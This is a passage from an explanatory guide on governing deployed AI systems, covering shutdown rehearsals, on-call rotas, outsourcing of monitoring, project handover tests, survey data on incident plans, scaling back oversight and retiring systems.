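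The failed shutdown at OpenAI is a strong argument for testing the shutdown switch regularly, but it can't show how much time a rehearsal saves. An organisation can measure this by staging a fault without warning, recording how long staff take to declare it, contain it and find the people affected, and repeating the exercise after three months. The times will probably be a little better than in a real incident, because a staged fault has a known cause and happens when the organisers are available.

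Rehearsals are worth more for some grades of incident than for others. The retailer's earlier fault cost $6,000 a day, or $250 an hour. A two-hour rehearsal for ten people at $50 an hour each costs $1,000, so it would have to save four hours on such faults to pay for itself. With stolen accounts or wrong advice about allergens, a single hour can matter far more. The retailer should therefore rehearse grade 1 incidents, including one at night, and use a written checklist for the rest.

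## Staffing the work and handing over from a project

Reviews, release checks and rehearsals all need people with time set aside for them. ISACA asked respondents who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm in their organisation. They most often named the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%), and 20% did not know. Before launch, an organisation can settle who is responsible by filling five roles.

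| Role | Main work | At the retailer with 20,000 support conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Decides what the system may do, holds the budget and answers for the results | Head of quality |
| Reviewers | Read random samples and judge the answers | Two customer-service employees who know the current policies |
| Engineer on call | Answers alarms, contains faults and saves evidence | One of eight engineers, in turn |
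| Legal contact | Decides which reports the law requires, and sends them | Company lawyer, with a deputy for weekends |
| Person with authority to switch the system off | Stops it at any hour without asking permission | Engineer on call, or the night supervisor |

One person can hold several roles, but some combinations are risky. An engineer who wrote an instruction shouldn't be the only judge of whether it works. The authority to switch off the system can go to someone who is already awake. In a hospital, for example, the senior nurse on night duty can take a faulty alarm out of use and tell the wards to screen patients themselves while an engineer is still logging in.

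### Covering every hour of the week

Keeping one seat occupied at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time contract of 40 hours a week covers 2,080 hours, but 40 days of holiday, sickness and training reduce that to about 1,760. One seat therefore needs five people. If each costs the employer $150,000 a year, the seat costs $750,000 a year.

An on-call rota is much cheaper because the engineer can sleep or do other work until an alarm goes off. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping large online services running, explains how many people a rota needs. Google's engineers spend at most 25% of their time on call, and two are always on call, one as the main contact and one in support. That requires at least eight engineers (2/0.25), each on call for one week in four. If two sites share the work, Google wants at least six engineers at each. Sites in distant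 time zones can each cover their own daytime, which avoids night shifts and the harm they do to health.

The number of incidents matters as much as the number of people. Google finds that one incident takes about six hours of work on average, including finding the cause and writing the review, so it allows no more than two per 12-hour shift. A typical shift should have none. Google's engineers have five minutes to respond to an alarm about a service the public uses, and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. The retailer wants to contain its most serious incidents within 15 minutes, so it needs the five-minute response time.

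A rota can also be too large. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely deal with the live system lose touch with it. If two engineers are on call each week, there are 26 turns in a quarter, so a rota of 40 would leave at least 14 engineers without one. Google compensates engineers for out-of-hours work with time off or money. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter of a later book, warns that sound arithmetic isn't enough if a rota ignores incentives and human nature.

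These rules come from one company's experience with services such as Search and Gmail, and a smaller organisation may have to compromise. If four engineers take turns being on call, each still serves one week in four. But if one leaves, the others serve one week in three until the organisation finds a replacement.

The retailer's yearly costs might look like this, with invented rates of pay:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
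|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 250 conversations a day at two minutes each, or 1.73 posts at $60,000 | $104,000 |
| System owner | Half a post at $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Engineer for tests, alarms and repairs | One post at $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Standby pay | Two people for 128 hours a week outside office hours, at $5 an hour each | $67,000 |
| Legal contact | 50 hours at $200 | $10,000 |
| Test runs and a judge model | Supplier's charges | $10,000 |

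The total is $401,000. At about that price, continuous oversight pays for itself if it catches roughly two faults a year that would otherwise last 45 days. Standby pay is a small part of the total only because the retailer already employs eight engineers for other work. A company with three engineers would have to hire more or buy cover from outside. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said hiring can be difficult, and one warned that an organisation without enough AI experts may develop blind spots and become overconfident.

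### In-house staff, suppliers and outside firms

An organisation can keep the work in-house, rely on the supplier's monitoring, buy a managed service from an outside company, or pay the firm that did the original project a retainer (a fee for being available when needed). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that no single party can see every sign of harm, because the evidence is spread across cloud companies, developers and the businesses that use their models.

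| Arrangement | What it can see | How fast it can act | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Conversations, policies and complaints, but not the supplier's servers | Within minutes if someone is on call | It judges its own work, and managers may prefer good news |
| Supplier's monitoring | The model, the servers and faults that affect many customers | Within minutes for its own service, but it may not know that a deployer's answers are wrong | Reporting a fault or restricting the model can cost it sales |
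| Managed service | The logs and alarms that the organisation shares | Within minutes to raise an alarm, longer to repair anything | It saves money by looking less closely |
| Retainer with the project firm | The system as it was at handover, and whatever the client sends later | Often the next working day | It may have to report a fault in its own work, and it sells further projects |

A retainer is useful for retests and difficult diagnoses but provides poor emergency cover. If the retailer's assistant develops its usual fault at 6 p.m. on Friday and the firm replies at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. At $250 an hour, the fault has by then cost $15,750, more than half of the $30,000 the retailer is prepared to lose.

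A managed service can cover nights for less than the cost of five employees because several clients share the same staff. But one change by a model supplier can affect all of those clients at once. If an analyst looks after 20 clients and needs 15 minutes for each, the last client waits four and three-quarter hours for help to begin. A buyer should ask how many clients share an analyst and how the provider decides which to help first.

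An in-house team still leaves a problem of trust. One of Rao and colleagues' participants asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Twice a year, an outside firm could reread a random sample of reviewed conversations as a partial check on the retailer's own reviewers.

The organisation must keep some responsibilities whichever arrangement it chooses. Only the retailer can decide what its returns policy is, how much harm it will accept and when a faulty assistant is worse than none. It can let an outside analyst switch the assistant off under agreed conditions, but its own staff must also be able to do so in case the analyst doesn't answer. It also remains answerable to its customers. Aesthetify told the court in Hamm that a contractor had built its chatbot, but the court ruled against it.

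The retailer could sensibly keep the owner and reviewers in-house, require the supplier to report model faults, and buy night cover only if its own rota is too small.

### Handing over at the end of a project

The UK's College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring*, guidance for police forces that adopt AI tools, covers the move from trial to everyday use. It advises a force to appoint an ongoing product manager, who watches for drift, tracks the weaknesses testers found, and makes sure the protections against them still work. The force should set thresholds that trigger human review, retesting, retraining and a return to its ethics committee. It should also retest at regular intervals, even when nothing has crossed a threshold. Chief constables remain accountable for the technologies they buy and authorise.

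In any organisation, the product manager or system owner should join the project before it ends, while the people who know the system can still answer questions. A signed list of documents is weak evidence that the new team can run the system, so each item in the handover needs a test.

| Item | Test |
|---|---|
| Named owner and deputy | Each can explain the worst plausible error and how long a fault may last, and has hours for the work in their job plan |
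| Budget | Next year's approved budget includes staff, test runs and standby pay |
| Working alarms | The project team stages a fault without warning, and the right person responds within the time limit |
| Rehearsed shutdown | The person on call switches the system off at night without help, and staff use the fallback for an hour |
| Access to logs | An employee who did not build the system explains an old decision from the records |
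| Known weaknesses | The owner can show which check covers each one |
| Re-test date | The date is in a named person's calendar, and that person has already run the tests once alone |
| Independence from the project team | The organisation removes the team's accounts for a week, and everything still works |

The last test can reveal problems that the others miss. For example, alarms may still go to a contractor's email address, or the nightly tests may run on a contractor's account and stop when the contract ends. An organisation can fix this in a day if it finds the problem during the handover, but if it finds out six months later, it may have had no alarms in the meantime.

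The College of Policing also recommends mapping what else would be affected if the force had to stop the tool. At the retailer, the warehouse might use the assistant's records to plan for returned goods. If so, switching the assistant off would leave the warehouse with too few staff a few days later.

The two teams should work together for about a month. The project team can lead for the first fortnight and only observe for the second, while the new owner handles every alarm. The client can hold back part of the fee, perhaps 10%, until all the tests pass. This gives the firm a reason to finish the handover, which is easy to neglect once the system is live.

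### How a small organisation can manage

A dental practice can't put eight engineers on a rota. It does have one advantage over the retailer, which is that its staff can read everything. If its assistant has 40 conversations a day, reading all of them at two minutes each takes 80 minutes. The retailer would need 667 hours a day to do the same. The practice can reduce the work and the risk further in four ways:

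- Narrower use: the assistant answers questions about opening hours, prices and directions, and passes everything else to reception.
- Office hours only: the assistant runs for 50 hours a week instead of 168, and a contact form replaces it at other times.
- Staff approval: a receptionist confirms each booking before the patient receives it.
- Automatic shut-off: software replaces the assistant with the form if it fails the fixed questions twice in a row, if messages exceed 100 an hour, or if nobody has confirmed the morning check by 9:30.

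The morning confirmation protects against the most likely failure in a small organisation: the one person who looks after the system is ill or has left. But an automatic shut-off can respond only to what software can measure, so it won't detect a wrong price that the fixed questions don't cover. It is also unsuitable where stopping the system would do harm.

Dependence on one person can build up slowly. Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles* treats it as a warning sign if an organisation's first reliability engineer does more than a fair share of the operational work, or is the only one who changes how the service is set up. A practice can test for this dependence by having its expert take two weeks' holiday without being contacted.

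The work rarely needs a new committee. Interviewees in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) advised teams with few resources to add AI checks to their existing risk, compliance and security controls. The dental practice could add three questions about the assistant to its monthly safety meeting. But it should not use the system if an error could seriously injure someone and the practice can neither staff the oversight nor have a competent person check the output before it affects the patient.

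### How many organisations have these arrangements

Surveys suggest that many organisations have plans but far fewer have tested them. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) collected 351 responses between February and May 2025. Pacific AI sponsored it and recruited some of the respondents through its own newsletter. The advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026 for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). The other figures come from an ISACA poll, reported in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) and *The AI Security Gap*.

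| Arrangement | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A role or office for AI governance | 59% | Gradient Flow |
| A playbook for AI incidents | 54% | Gradient Flow |
| Monitoring of AI systems in production | 48% | Gradient Flow |
| A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% | ISACA |
| A tested response plan for AI incidents | 20% | Grant Thornton |
| A documented shutdown process, regularly tested | 12% | ISACA |

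The later surveys asked about tested plans and reached different people, so the fall from 54% to 20% and 12% doesn't mean practice got worse between 2025 and 2026. Gradient Flow cautions that a yes-or-no question can't show how thorough a playbook is. Its 48% for monitoring is also hard to interpret. Only 30% of the organisations surveyed had put generative AI into production, so some of those without monitoring may have had little to monitor.

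All three organisations have some interest in the subject. Grant Thornton sells advice, and ISACA sells training and certificates in AI audit and risk. Even so, a tested plan is less common than the use of AI. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations in Grant Thornton's survey were piloting, expanding or running AI agents with access to their data and processes. In ISACA's poll, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI systems down. Smaller firms are worse placed. In Gradient Flow's survey, 36% of those with up to 500 employees had an incident playbook. Among all respondents to that survey, 34% said a lack of budget or resources held back AI governance, and 45% blamed pressure to release products quickly. US hospitals report more checking of their predictive models than these businesses do, although the hospitals answered different questions.

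*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reviews the published safety policies of 11 AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About half describe a dedicated framework for responding to incidents. Others, such as OpenAI and Cohere, mention a response plan without operational details. Eight clearly offer rewards to outsiders who report flaws. The companies' internal practice may be better or worse than what they publish, so a deployer that wants to rely on its supplier's response team should ask for the contract to state the team's hours, phone number and response times.

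*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. The true share is surely higher, since faults that companies quietly fix are mostly missing from the database. In the study of generative AI cloud services, which used internal records, automated monitors detected more than 60% of incidents.

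Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring rule in the EU AI Act, against 5.3% of the others. They judged compliance partly by how each incident was detected, so the two groups were bound to differ, and the gap is weaker support for monitoring than it appears.

### Reducing oversight

An organisation can reduce oversight when the risk falls. Suppose the retailer moves most of its customers to an ordinary order-tracking page, and the assistant's volume falls from 20,000 conversations a day to 5,000. The same fault now causes 50 extra errors a day, costing $1,500, so losses take 20 days instead of five to reach the $30,000 limit. The retailer can then review 100 conversations a day instead of 250, which is still enough to find such a fault within about ten days in most cases. This saves five hours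 a day, about the work of one full-time employee.

Before making a cut like this, the owner can check which past faults the reduced plan would have found in time. If the retailer had six faults last year and the smaller sample would have found only three in time, the cut is too large. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends setting a target for the average time to detection, reviewing it periodically, and responding more strongly, such as with an external audit, when the organisation misses it. An owner who keeps missing the target cannot justify reducing the work.

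It is safer to cut one activity at a time and keep those that cost little, such as the hourly fixed questions and the shutdown rehearsal. The owner should also write down why the reduction was reasonable and what should lead someone to reverse it. Otherwise a successor may see a small monitoring budget, assume the system was always low-risk, and still assume so after the system gains the power to issue refunds.

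### Retiring a system

Permanently switching off a system stops it from making new errors but leaves the old ones in place. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for what remains, such as wrong labels in records, routines that still assume the system's output, and employees who have forgotten how to do the work without it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long an algorithm's effects can last after its use ends. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm that selected applications for fraud checks and treated dual nationality as one of its risk factors. As Frimpong recounts, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. Reports from that year indicate that fewer than half of the recognised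 victims had received compensation, although the algorithm had been out of use for well over a year.

Frimpong proposes a withdrawal procedure of 13 steps. For most organisations, these are the essential ones:

1. Record who decided to withdraw the system, and why.
2. Save its outputs, logs and versions before anyone deletes them.
3. Review its incidents and near misses.
4. Find the labels and scores it left in other records, and correct or mark them.
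5. Look for procedures and software that still expect its output.
6. Check that staff can do the work without it, and train them if they can't.
7. Keep a way for people to challenge its past decisions.
8. Name someone who is responsible for the remaining problems.

Suppose the retailer retires software that marked 3,000 customers as likely to abuse returns. If those marks stay in the customer database, employees may go on refusing these customers' returns for years, and a replacement model could learn from the marks. The retailer should delete the marks or have staff review them before training any model on the data. It should also cancel the old system's passwords and access tokens.

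Frimpong proposes the procedure but doesn't test it. The evidence that retired systems keep influencing decisions is also uneven. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down women's CVs, but no independent account establishes whether the tool changed how recruiters judged applicants afterwards.

Frimpong acknowledges that organisations have good reason to avoid the procedure, because naming a responsible person and documenting failures can create evidence against them. He therefore expects it to work mainly where a regulator or a large customer requires it and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly. An organisation can make the last step easier by naming the person at launch, before any failure has occurred.
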